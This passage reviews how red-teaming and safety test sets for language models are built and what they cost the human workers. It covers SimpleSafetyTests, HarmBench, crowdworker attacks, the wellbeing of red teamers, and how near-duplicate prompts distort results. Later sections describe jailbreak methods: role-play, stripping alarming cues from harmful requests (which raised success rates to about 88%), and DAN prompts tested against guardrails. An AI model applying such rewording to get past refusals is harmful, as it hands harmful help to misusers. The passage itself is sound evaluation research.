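*SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 hand-written English prompts that almost any model should refuse. They cover five areas, chosen because the harms are severe and common: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. Each area has ten questions and ten commands. One author drafted the prompts, the others revised them over several rounds, and at least three people independently checked each finished prompt for coherence and validity.

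Checks like these should catch the vague and unanswerable requests that Souly and colleagues found in older sets. They are less likely to reveal a missing topic, because the checkers read only existing prompts. The harm in the prompts is also very obvious. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not often type anything so clear-cut, but argue that a model that fails on simple prompts will probably fail on subtler ones too.

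The main drawback of writing prompts by hand is that the sets are small. With 20 prompts per area, a single answer changes that area's failure rate by five percentage points. When Vidgen and colleagues tested 15 models, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers, while Dolly v2 gave unsafe answers to 69% of the prompts in its default setting. The set can therefore identify models that often give unsafe answers, but it can't rank those that rarely do. A model that failed on 3% of dangerous requests would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of a perfect score on 100 prompts drawn at random from such requests. The prompts in this set weren't drawn at random, so a perfect score is even weaker evidence of how a model handles requests outside it.

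Vidgen and colleagues would like to use language models to write variations of each prompt, but they warn that relying on one model, or on a model they are also testing, could bias the results.

### HarmBench's rules for choosing requests

*HarmBench* is larger, with 510 requests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Several of them then wrote requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. Each request had to break a law or a widely held norm, so that most reasonable people wouldn't want a public model to comply.

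| Kind of request | Number | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A short request on its own |
| Copyright | 100 | A request to reproduce protected text |
| Contextual | 100 | A request with background text that it refers to |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request with an image that it refers to |

Mazeika and colleagues also wanted many of the requests to ask for information that was hard to find with a search engine, since a model adds little danger by repeating what anyone can look up. To test this, one of them spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three sets. The search succeeded for 55% of the requests from MaliciousInstruct, 50% of those from AdvBench, and none of those from HarmBench's contextual set.

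This test is good evidence that answers to many AdvBench requests would add little to what a web search provides, although it rests on one person and 20 requests per set. The zero for HarmBench is less informative, because the contextual requests are designed in a way that makes their answers almost impossible to find by searching. One asks for a misleading political email tailored to a particular voter, using details included in the request. No website will have that email, but a malicious person could write it without much help. The test also left out the 200 standard requests, which have few near-duplicates, although Mazeika and colleagues modelled them partly on AdvBench.

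Souly and colleagues' one-hour rule for StrongREJECT did almost the opposite by keeping answers easy to look up and grade. Mazeika and colleagues didn't need such a rule because they counted an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to comply, even if its code had errors. They found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on the other kinds of text request, so a set with only short, standalone requests could make a model look safer than it is.

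Mazeika and colleagues also went through their candidate requests several times and removed or changed any that many people might want answered for innocent reasons. For example, they would exclude a question about genetically modifying a virus, because the students and researchers who might ask it probably far outnumber the attackers.

That reasoning is sound for a test of whether models refuse what they should, since developers may want their models to answer such questions. But the virus question is severe without being overt, and a set that excludes such questions can't show how a model handles them. Mazeika and colleagues also removed potentially dangerous information from the background texts before publishing them. This was responsible, but it makes the published requests less severe than a real attacker's might be.

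### Crowdworkers repeat what works

Researchers can collect many more prompts by paying members of the public to write them. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They told the workers to make an AI assistant behave badly and say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. Each worker wrote a short plan and then talked with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. After each message, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one.

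About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. They averaged around 620 conversations each, compared with 28 for the other workers, so one person's habits can appear hundreds of times. Ganguli and colleagues checked that these prolific workers didn't change their main findings, which compare different kinds of model, but the collection may still not represent how people in general attack a model.

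The pay encouraged repetition because most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so writing faster raised their hourly pay. Some workers filled in a template requesting an insulting term for a chosen target, with the term starting with a chosen letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, that template would produce 520 requests, as many as AdvBench contains. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many attacks came from templates, so we don't know how common this was.

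The attacks also covered some topics more than others. Reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen attacks and gave each one up to two of 20 topic tags. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. The instructions probably explain part of this, since three of the five most common topics involve offensive speech, which the workers had been told to look for. As a safeguard, workers could also choose topics they felt able to tolerate, which may have made the most disturbing subjects rarer.

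Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for harmful code in their workers' attacks, although the models had learned some programming. They suggest that recruiting more experts or mentioning code in the instructions might have produced some. In their own informal tests, asking a model to play a malicious character could work, but they found no such role-play attacks in the released data. A year later, pretend scenarios dominated the jailbreaks that people shared online.

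One possible reason is that many of the workers didn't need a trick. About 46% of the attacks (17,739) were aimed at a single model whose good behaviour depended on 14 example conversations, and it may have refused too rarely for role-play to be worthwhile. The workers also finished before ChatGPT's release, when there were no large forums to copy jailbreaks from. We can't tell which mattered more, but both suggest that what crowdworkers write depends heavily on the model they attack and the tricks they already know.

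### Conversations are hard to turn into test prompts

A conversation is hard to turn into a test item because later messages respond to the model's replies. For example, someone might ask a cinema's chatbot about a director, then about that director's latest film, and finally, "So how does it end?" The first message is harmless, and the last makes no sense on its own. A researcher could replay the whole exchange to a new model, but that model would be continuing from replies it never gave. Rewriting the exchange as a single question makes it usable but replaces the worker's wording with the researcher's.

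Raters also find it harder to agree on whether a conversation succeeded. When Ganguli and colleagues compared the original workers' ratings with those of three reviewers, Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 after they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Vidgen and colleagues reported 0.83 for judgements of whether answers to their 100 prompts were unsafe. Short, overt requests probably make judging easier, but Vidgen's annotators also had training and detailed guidelines, whereas Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

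Most dataset builders use single prompts rather than conversations of several turns. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had worked with red-teaming datasets, 12 who had created their own and 10 who had reused existing ones. Nineteen focused on single prompts. One of the other three explained that a model may refuse a plain request but answer it after several turns that hide the purpose. A collection of single prompts can't test for this weakness.

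### A few experts and a larger team

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, produced safety training data for an open model. They expanded an existing list of 60 kinds of harm to more than 120, adding cybersecurity and region-specific risks. Six expert annotators wrote about 1,200 seed prompts, roughly ten for each kind of harm. The experts then guided 54 outsourced workers, who used language models to help write another 50,000 prompts.

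| Writers | Number of writers | Prompts or conversations | Average per writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author who drafted SimpleSafetyTests | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Ganguli and colleagues' most active workers | about 50 | about 31,200 | about 620 |
| Ganguli and colleagues' other workers | about 274 | about 7,800 | about 28 |
| K2 experts | 6 | about 1,200 | about 200 |
| K2 outsourced workers, with model help | 54 | 50,000 | about 930 |

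The experts wrote only about 2% of the K2 prompts. The rest amount to around 42 per seed, compared with about ten in AdvBench, so there was plenty of opportunity for near-duplicates. Human workers may have noticed and avoided repetition, and the long list of harms should have spread their attention. Liu, Tan and colleagues say the expansion greatly increased the dataset's diversity, but they report no measurement. They also don't name the models used, so we can't tell whether safety training made any of the prompts milder.

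"Expert" can also mean several things. The only qualification Liu, Tan and colleagues mention is a bachelor's degree in an unspecified subject. Someone skilled at writing safety prompts may not know enough chemistry or finance to write a realistic request about either. Ganguli and colleagues had a similar concern that some of their crowdworkers, who asked about weapons and drugs, might not be able to judge the answers.

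### How writers decide what counts as a good prompt

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 20 of whom treated red teaming as a search through an enormous range of possible prompts. These 20 wanted prompts that cause failures and that together cover as much of the range as possible. Several also wanted diverse prompts, to avoid near-duplicates. The other two treated red teaming more like detecting offensive or contradictory text.

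By these standards, a good prompt makes a model fail in a way that the other prompts don't. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues object that these standards leave out who would send the prompt and who might be hurt by the answer. Their interviewees rarely had a particular group in mind, such as teenagers or older adults. The objection matters most for claims about real-world risk. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model has any weaknesses can reasonably ignore how common each prompt would be.

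Writers also have to decide what is harmful, and their choices can be personal. One interviewee, who took requests from AdvBench, preferred those about illegal activities to those about fake celebrity news because he considered them more severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how they were labelled. Copyright requests make up about a fifth of HarmBench, and Mazeika and colleagues say its categories roughly follow recent regulatory debate and prominent lawsuits against AI companies. A team working in another country or another year might have included far fewer copyright requests.

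Many of these choices reflect English-language and American concerns. The four usage policies behind HarmBench all came from American companies, and the 100 prompts by Vidgen and colleagues are all in English. One interviewee said his team collected social stigmas from people and published papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. Another was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law where he worked differed from the law at home. Translating prompts won't settle such questions. Liu, Tan and colleagues address the problem more directly by adding region-specific risks, though someone still has to decide which regions to include.

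Even within one country, the writers may be an unusual group. Of the 115 crowdworkers who answered a survey by Ganguli and colleagues, none were under 25 and nearly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the national share. All 22 interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, and none had worked with specialists from other fields on red teaming. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic datasets than about companies' private ones. The interviews show how personal judgement enters a dataset, but can't measure how much it changes the prompts.

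### Taking the categories from criminal law

Researchers can rely less on their own intuition by starting from a list that somebody else made for another purpose. For LJ-Bench, Tseng and colleagues used California law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced criminal law in many US states. Of their 76 types of crime, they took 41 from California law that had barely appeared in earlier datasets. The other 35, such as phishing and hacking, were already in those datasets.

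They wrote four to 20 questions for each type of crime, 630 in total. The questions cover how someone might prepare, where and when the crime might happen, and how its effects might spread. Each question had to be specific, answerable with verifiable facts, and different from the others about the same crime. The questions average about 19 words, compared with 14 in HarmBench. Tseng and colleagues treat length as a sign of specificity, although a long question can still be vague.

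The legal list helps most with coverage. Tseng and colleagues report that earlier datasets had no questions about human trafficking or embezzlement, serious crimes that a writer might not think of. Other researchers can also check the dataset against the published law to see what is missing, which they can't do if the categories were never written down.

But a criminal code leaves out harm that isn't a crime. Asking how to hide an eating disorder is legal, but a bad answer could do serious damage, so SimpleSafetyTests includes this area. The law also doesn't determine how many questions each crime should get or how to word them. LJ-Bench averages about eight questions per type of crime, a number that doesn't reflect how common or harmful each crime is.

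Using American law also builds a national bias into the categories. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge this and link each crime to legal provisions in Canada, China and the United Nations system. These links help researchers in other countries find the local equivalent of a crime in the dataset, but they don't add offences that California law lacks, such as insulting a monarch.

The researchers also assume that anyone who asks one of their questions intends harm. This assumption, the reverse of HarmBench's rule, lets them keep questions that a law student or a novelist might ask. It also makes one of their main findings harder to interpret. Jailbreaks scored higher on the new types of crime than on those in earlier datasets, which Tseng and colleagues interpret as evidence of blind spots in the models. That may be right, since developers may have trained their models less on embezzlement than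 on bombs, but the new questions may also sound more innocent. To help separate the two explanations, raters could score how overtly harmful each question sounds, and researchers could then compare old and new crimes using questions with similar scores.

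## What does the work cost the people who do it?

Researchers who want people to write harmful prompts have to pay them and consider how the work affects them. The pay and the effects both depend on the task. Inventing a harmful prompt means imagining what a malicious person would want and how they might ask for it. Reading the answers exposes workers to whatever the model produces. Labelling means reading each answer closely enough to judge how harmful it is, often for many answers in a row.

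The same person often writes the attacks, compares the model's replies and rates how well the attacks worked, as the crowdworkers did for Ganguli and colleagues. This makes it hard to tell from studies of "red teaming" which part of the work caused any distress they report.

Published projects pay a few dollars per prompt or less. The psychological harm is less certain. In interviews, professionals describe distress that outlasts the working day, while surveys from two large projects found very little distress. These findings are compatible because the researchers asked different people different questions about different amounts of work.

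### What the money buys

Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human ratings of 1,361 answers, with five labelers rating each one. That comes to about $1.84 per answer, or $0.37 per rating. The labelers may have received less, since the researchers hired them through a company, LabelBox.

This price covers only the labelling, because the requests already existed and models had written the answers. The labelling was demanding. Labellers had more than six pages of guidelines to follow. They had to imagine that they were malicious and wanted the request fulfilled, check facts with a search engine, and decode answers that a jailbreak had scrambled.

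Ganguli and colleagues usually paid crowdworkers by the set of five conversations, which works out at $1.50 to $1.90 for writing each one. They estimate that crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.54 for each attack in the dataset. They add that engineers' time and computing raised the full cost at least tenfold, to more than $15 per attack.

A smaller study suggests a higher price. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues paid 20 people $38 each for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, including 45 minutes attacking a chatbot. The participants made 82 attempts in total, averaging about 11 minutes each. At the session's hourly rate, each attempt cost roughly $2.80 to $3.50.

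| Work | What the researchers paid | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one answer once (Souly and colleagues) | $2,500 for 1,361 answers, five ratings each | $0.37 |
| Holding and rating one attack conversation (Ganguli and colleagues) | $7.50 to $9.50 for five | $1.50 to $1.90 |
| Making and documenting one attack about a stereotype (Kim and colleagues) | $38 for a session | about $2.80 to $3.50 |

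The projects used different kinds of workers in different years, so the table gives only a rough comparison. It suggests that an attack conversation costs at least four times as much as one rating of an answer. None of the projects hired people for their knowledge of chemistry or finance, and a realistic request written by such a specialist would presumably cost much more.

Even small payments can limit a study. Souly and colleagues ran out of money after labelers had rated answers to 17 jailbreaks on each of two models, but only nine on Llama 2 and four on GPT-4. That was too few to rank the jailbreaks reliably on Llama 2 or GPT-4. Their automatic judge can score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests, or 3,756 answers, for less than a dollar. Human ratings, at $1.84 per answer, would cost about $6,900. The automatic judge also spares people from reading the answers, although the researchers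 needed human ratings to check its accuracy.

### What professional red teamers say

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people whose jobs involve moderating, labelling or generating harmful material. In mid-2023, they surveyed 67 workers and interviewed 22, whom they found through technology companies, contractors and referrals. They then discussed their conclusions with 14 workers in two workshops. Only nine of the 67 survey respondents and seven of the 22 interviewees were red teamers. Six of those seven also labelled data, and three of the six moderated content too.

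The main finding about red teaming is that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves for doing it. Zhang and colleagues connect this to moral injury, lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers used language, then bringing that language back to the team.

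Another red teamer worked from a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this". Someone who runs prepared prompts sees the same kind of answers as someone who invents them, so this remark suggests that inventing prompts is an added burden. But it is one person's remark, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the seven felt worse when they succeeded.

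Moral injury was one of the three problems, out of 11, that workshop participants were least inclined to recognise, which is some reason for caution. However, only one participant identified as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer, so the doubts came mostly from people in other jobs.

The survey gives figures for all the workers together. Those who spent more hours a week with harmful content tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the link was somewhat stronger for hours worked without a break (0.43), so hours account for about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep. The average worker rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. A survey taken at one time can't show that the work caused the poor sleep. The red teamers also had much less exposure than most of the others, with a median of 15 hours a week, while 61% of the whole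 sample had 30 to 40 hours.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) explain why red teaming might be harder on people than moderation. A moderator looks at material somebody else made, whereas a red teamer plays a malicious character and helps create the material. The researchers compare red teamers to actors because they take on hostile roles, to conflict photographers because they document disturbing things, and to therapists because they may have to come to terms with their own part in possible harm.

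The paper draws on earlier research, including *AURA*, with which it shares an author, and adds no new interviews. Its most relevant evidence is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when the learner communicated only by text.

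So knowing that a conversation is artificial doesn't prevent stress. But the experiment provides little evidence about lasting harm, and it is only loosely comparable to red teaming, because its participants pretended to hurt someone, while a red teamer usually asks a chatbot for text that could hurt someone else.

### When the harmful answers are about you

Of the studies described here, only Kim and colleagues' measured people before and after they wrote attacks. All 20 participants were students or graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, who are commonly stereotyped as less able. Their task was to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express that stereotype. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

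| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | |

The effect size compares the average change with how much the changes varied from person to person:

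d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

A value of 1.08 means the average rise in distress was slightly larger than the typical spread around it, so most people became more distressed, but it doesn't measure how distressed they became. The statistical evidence is strong for the changes in distress and negative emotions (p < 0.001). It is much weaker for the fall in group esteem (p = 0.049), and with six measures, one result at that level could easily be due to chance.

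Five participants (25%) reacted in ways that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some felt ashamed or drained, and others began to doubt their own prospects. Several took the chatbot's insults as a summary of what society privately thinks, so the insults were harder to dismiss than one person's opinion.

In the interviews, participants described benefits, including pride in their skill, a more critical attitude to chatbots and a sense of protecting others from the same treatment. Most were willing to take part again, and 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. These accounts deserve weight, but nobody measured pride or critical awareness before the task, and scores on the scale for positive emotions didn't change.

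Success was painful for some of them too. One participant told the researchers, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry." Another felt relieved when the chatbot refused to insult her group. But a participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make a chatbot call him inferior. The statistics don't show whether success or failure was worse. People who found the task more frustrating had a larger rise in negative emotions (a correlation of 0.54), but Kim and colleagues report no correlation between distress and the number of successful attacks. The claim that success causes distress therefore depends on interviews in both studies.

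Without a control group, we also can't tell whether writing the prompts or reading the answers caused the rise in distress. A better test would randomly assign people to invent prompts, run prepared ones or label saved answers on the same topic, and measure their distress before the task, right after it and a month later. Kim and colleagues didn't follow up, so they can't rule out that the distress faded within hours.

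### The surveys that found little harm

Ganguli and colleagues report that their red team enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. But the survey results they publish come from the people who reviewed finished conversations, not from those who wrote the attacks. Fifteen reviewers returned 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "ashamed" and 1.73 for "attentive".

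This is good evidence that most of the reviewers tolerated reading and labelling, but weak evidence about inventing attacks, for which the researchers cite only surveys in general and informal feedback. Responses were also sporadic because the researchers sent the survey by hand through a group chat, and reviewers who disliked the work may have been less likely to answer.

DeepMind's Sparrow project provides a larger set of responses. Its researchers trained a chatbot to follow a list of rules, with help from people who tried to make it break one rule at a time or chose the best of several replies. People reported a worse effect on their wellbeing than from similar tasks without harmful language in only 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%). We would expect a much higher figure if the work regularly harmed people in the way that some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees describe.

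### Why both can be right

The 2.3% is a share of surveys, which may differ from the share of people. For example, if 100 people had filled in the 533 surveys, the 12 reports of a bad experience could have come from as few as one person (1%) or as many as 12 (12%).

Interviews have the opposite limitation. Zhang and colleagues looked for people with experience of harmful content and asked how it had affected them. This is a good way to find out what the harm is like, but it can't show how common the harm is. If one worker in 40 suffers badly, interviewers who look for such people can find several, while a survey of the whole workforce will still look reassuring.

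The content also differed. Some of Sparrow's rules covered threats and stereotypes, but others barred the chatbot from giving financial advice or claiming to have feelings, and getting it to break those rules is unlikely to distress anyone. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees reported exposure to child sexual abuse material and violent extremism, so an average across Sparrow's tasks is weak evidence about the worst parts of their work.

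Sparrow's participants could also skip any task or rule to protect their wellbeing without losing pay. People who expected a topic to upset them could avoid it, which should have lowered the number of bad reports. The number may therefore be low because of this safeguard, not because the material was harmless. Employees who have a quota and a release date to meet are less free to refuse.

Length of exposure probably matters too, since a crowdworker can stop after a few tasks while a professional comes back every week. But it can't be the only factor, because Kim and colleagues found a clear rise in distress after 45 minutes. Their participants were reading insults aimed at themselves, which may matter more than length of exposure.

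The wording of a question also affects the result. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted to continue even though their distress had risen, so a survey that asked only whether they enjoyed the task might have missed the problem. Participants may also overreport distress if knowing that a study is about psychological harm makes them pay more attention to their discomfort.

### How projects protect their workers

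Ganguli and colleagues consulted people who had worked on safety at large technology companies and adopted several of their suggestions. The researchers let writers choose topics they could tolerate, warned them about the material they might see, and encouraged them to take breaks, limit their time on the task and alternate it with less unpleasant work.

The reviewers received more protection than the writers. They saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it, they earned at least $20 an hour, and they shared a group chat with the researchers. Ganguli and colleagues gave them this support because they thought reviewing was riskier than writing. The interviews in *AURA* suggest that Ganguli's team may have underestimated the burden of writing, although nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

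The experts advised paying workers for their time, since quotas add stress to work that is already unpleasant. The researchers paid the reviewers this way but paid most of the writers per batch of conversations, which rewarded filling in templates. Paying writers by the hour would probably have reduced both the stress and the repetition, though each attack might have cost more.

Kim and colleagues went further because the risk to their participants was more personal. They screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven of the 117 who expressed interest. Participants could stop at any time with full pay, and staff trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. Afterwards, participants did a breathing exercise and were debriefed. The researchers admit that they could give this much individual attention only because the study was small.

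Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they had access to professional help such as therapy, but only 72% had used it. Among the nine red teamers, only five had. One interviewee who did red teaming said that the wellbeing sessions weren't open to vendors' staff.

Warnings only help if they are specific. Some of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees had expected an easy job, and several wanted to know in advance what they would be doing, what material they would see and how it might affect them. One workshop participant felt fully informed when she started, but called her team's current job advertisement absurdly vague. Kim and colleagues' recruitment notice mentioned the offensive content, and they explained the risks again aloud just before the session. None of these studies compared detailed warnings with vague ones, so we don't know how much distress a good warning prevents. It may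 work mainly by persuading the people most at risk not to take part.

### How protection changes the dataset

When workers can skip a topic, the dataset contains fewer prompts about it. Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 prompts spread evenly over ten topics, and workers skip one of those topics 80% of the time. If nobody writes the missing prompts, that topic gets 20 prompts instead of 100, too few to measure the attack success rate precisely. Those 20 may also come from two or three people who don't mind the topic, so they will probably be less varied than 20 prompts from 20 people.

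People avoid material that is painful to think about, such as child abuse or torture, so letting writers skip topics is likely to reduce the number of graphic and personal prompts. It is likely to have less effect on dangerous topics that sound dry, because a technical question about a pathogen may be no more upsetting to write than an exam question. The missing prompts are therefore not necessarily the most severe ones.

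Some researchers exclude distressing topics from the whole dataset instead of leaving the choice to each writer. Souly and colleagues left details of abuse, torture and murder out of StrongREJECT, apparently to protect the people who would use it. If only some writers skip a topic, the dataset will probably still include a few prompts about it. Once the designers exclude the topic, the dataset can't be used to test how a model handles it.

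Screening excludes particular people rather than topics. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, some of whom may have had the worst experiences of the stereotype. Excluding them was right, but it means the prompts reflect the experiences of people who were coping better. A similar problem arises when a team spares its members from working on attacks against their own group. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees didn't want a team made up only of white men, but also worried about the long-term effect of repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself. If outsiders write all the prompts about a stereotype, they may miss its subtler forms. Kim and colleagues' participants drew on their own lives. For example, a private tutor wrote a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor. But the study had no comparison group of outsiders, so we can't tell how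 much this improved the prompts.

Time limits also affect quality. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success, so a short session collects many beginners' attempts and ends soon after people learn what works. Longer sessions would probably produce more sophisticated attacks and more distress.

A worker who runs somebody else's prompts may feel less guilty but adds nothing new to the collection. Even templates that people adapt can make the collection narrower. Kim and colleagues provided optional templates for six strategies, and 37 of the 82 attempts used the one that asks the model to play a prejudiced character.

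A researcher might fill the gaps with a language model, which can't be hurt by the work in the way a person can. But a safety-trained model may refuse the same topics that people skip, so a dataset that combines the two could still have few prompts on those topics. An uncensored model avoids that problem, although somebody still has to check what it writes. It would also help if researchers recorded how often people skipped each topic and published the counts with the dataset. A user who sees only three prompts about a subject could then tell whether the writers avoided it or were never assigned it.

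## How much does the source of the prompts change a test result?

The attack success rate gives too little weight to topics that prompt writers avoid and too much to requests that a dataset repeats. Suppose a test set has 100 prompts, of which 20 make the same request in slightly different words and the other 80 each make a different request. If the target model answers all 20 versions of the repeated request and eight of the other prompts, its attack success rate is 28%. But it has answered only nine of the 81 distinct requests, or 11%.

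Suppose the model refuses the repeated request but still answers the other eight. The rate by prompt falls by 20 percentage points, from 28% to 8%, while the rate by distinct request falls by only about one point, to 10%. The 28% would be the better figure if a fifth of real misusers made the repeated request, but in most test sets the repetition comes from how researchers built the set, as with the small pool of seed prompts behind AdvBench.

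### How many separate tests does a set contain?

Repetition also makes a result less certain than the number of prompts suggests. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated prompts that would give an equally precise result:

effective sample size = N² ÷ (n₁² + n₂² + … + nₖ²)

N is the number of prompts and n₁ to nₖ are the sizes of the groups of near-duplicates, with a unique prompt counting as a group of one. In the example, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ (400 + 80), or about 21. A success rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 points with 100 unrelated prompts and about 19 points with 21.

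This formula assumes that the model always treats near-duplicates alike, answering all of them or none. Real models are less consistent, because their answers vary from one run to the next and small changes of wording can matter. If ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the formula becomes:

effective sample size = N² ÷ Σ nᵢ[1 + (nᵢ − 1)ρ]

The effective sample size is again 21 when ρ is 1, about 34 when ρ is 0.5, and 100 when ρ is 0. A researcher can estimate ρ from the test itself by checking how often the model answers some versions of a request and refuses others. AdvBench has 207 groups at the 0.90 threshold, so if results were perfectly consistent within each group, its effective sample size would be at most 207. Unequal group sizes would make it smaller.

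*Intent Laundering* concludes that near-duplicates make safety evaluations too optimistic. That is true only if models refuse the repeated requests more often than the others. They may well do so on AdvBench, since developers have had good reason to train models to refuse bomb-making requests, but in the example above repetition made the model look worse. The paper's own tests left out the near-duplicates, so they can't show how much duplication distorted earlier results.

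### The same models on three sets of requests

Those tests are still valuable because they hold most other things constant. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter sent requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to the same ten models, with no jailbreak added and the same model as judge. They then reworded every request to remove its triggering cues while trying to keep its purpose, and ran the test again. They repeated the procedure on StrongREJECT, with one model replaced by its successor.

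| Test set | Who wrote the requests | Requests tested | Mean success rate, original wording | Mean success rate, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Uncensored model | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench (standard requests) | People | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | People and models | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

In their original wording, the hand-written HarmBench requests succeeded almost three times as often as the model-written AdvBench requests, and their success rate was higher for all ten models. The gap was half a point for GPT-4o, 17 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 18 for Grok 4. We can't attribute this difference to who wrote the requests, because the two datasets also cover different topics. StrongREJECT's low rate is partly due to its refusal filter.

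Rewording the requests raised the mean by 69 to 85 points, a far larger effect than switching datasets. It also changed which models looked safest. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for first place by answering none of the original AdvBench requests, but it answered 95.65% of the reworded ones and came last. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from seventh place to first, although it still answered 79.71%. Results on the original AdvBench were therefore a poor guide to how the models handle calmer language.

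### Did the rewording change more than the cues?

Rewording a request to remove its alarming words can also remove detail, and even a good answer to the vaguer request might do little harm. Golchin and Wetter tried to guard against this by having the judge compare each answer with a description of the original request's purpose. They also applied a stricter rule to reworded requests, counting an answer only if it was both unsafe and usable in practice, whereas an answer to an original request only had to be unsafe.

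The judge is the weaker part of the design. GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the answers, so an error it made in rewording a request could recur when it judged the answer. The researchers compared its ratings with human ones, a useful check on individual answers. Even a very unreliable judge would not remove the effect. If half of the successes on the reworded AdvBench requests were false, the rate would still be about 44%, and about 96% would have to be false for it to fall back to 3.86%.

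It is harder to know how much of the rise comes from the missing cues. The researchers didn't test requests that were reworded just as thoroughly but kept the cues, so something else about the new wording may have helped to get past the refusals. If so, the reworded requests are partly jailbreak prompts, and the rise from 4% to 88% probably overstates how often a model would help a criminal who merely avoided incriminating words.

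Both researchers work for Labelbox, the data-labelling company that supplied Souly and colleagues' raters. Labelbox could gain business if AI developers stopped trusting free public datasets. That is a reason to want an independent replication, which the published details should make possible. It doesn't make the results wrong, and the effect did carry over to StrongREJECT, which the researchers hadn't used to develop the rewording.

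### When a guardrail has seen the test before

Guardrails bring an additional complication, because their developers often train them on the same public datasets that researchers use to test them. If a share o of the test prompts also appeared in training, and the guardrail catches a share s of those prompts and a share u of new ones, then:

measured detection rate = o × s + (1 − o) × u

Suppose a guardrail catches every prompt it was trained on and 60% of new ones. If 40% of the test set was in its training data, it will score 76%. Someone who installs it expecting that rate will find that it catches only about 60% of the new prompts attackers write.

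Zizzo and colleagues tested 15 guardrails on two groups of datasets. Four of the guardrails were classifiers they trained themselves on most of the first group, keeping a fifth of it for testing. They used none of the second group for training. The other 11 guardrails came from elsewhere, and the two groups were not chosen based on what those guardrails had been trained on.

| Guardrail | Trained by the researchers | Harmful prompts found, first group | Harmful prompts found, second group |
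|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Yes | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| BERT | Yes | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest | Yes | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | No | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | No | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| LangKit injection detection | No | 40.6% | 65.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | No | 21.7% | 55.1% |

All four classifiers the researchers trained found fewer harmful prompts in the second group, with losses of 5 to 22 points. DeBERTa, the best of them, also raised more false alarms. It flagged about 0.4% of harmless prompts in the first group and about 2.9% in the second, as calculated from the published figures.

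Unfamiliar data may not explain all of these differences. In the lower half of the table, Llama Guard 2 lost 24 points although the researchers hadn't trained it on either group, and ProtectAI v2 gained 33. The two groups evidently contain different kinds of prompt, and each guardrail handles some kinds better than others. LangKit's detector, for example, compares a prompt with known jailbreaks, and the second group includes some of the best-known ones, from JailbreakChat and a set of DAN prompts.

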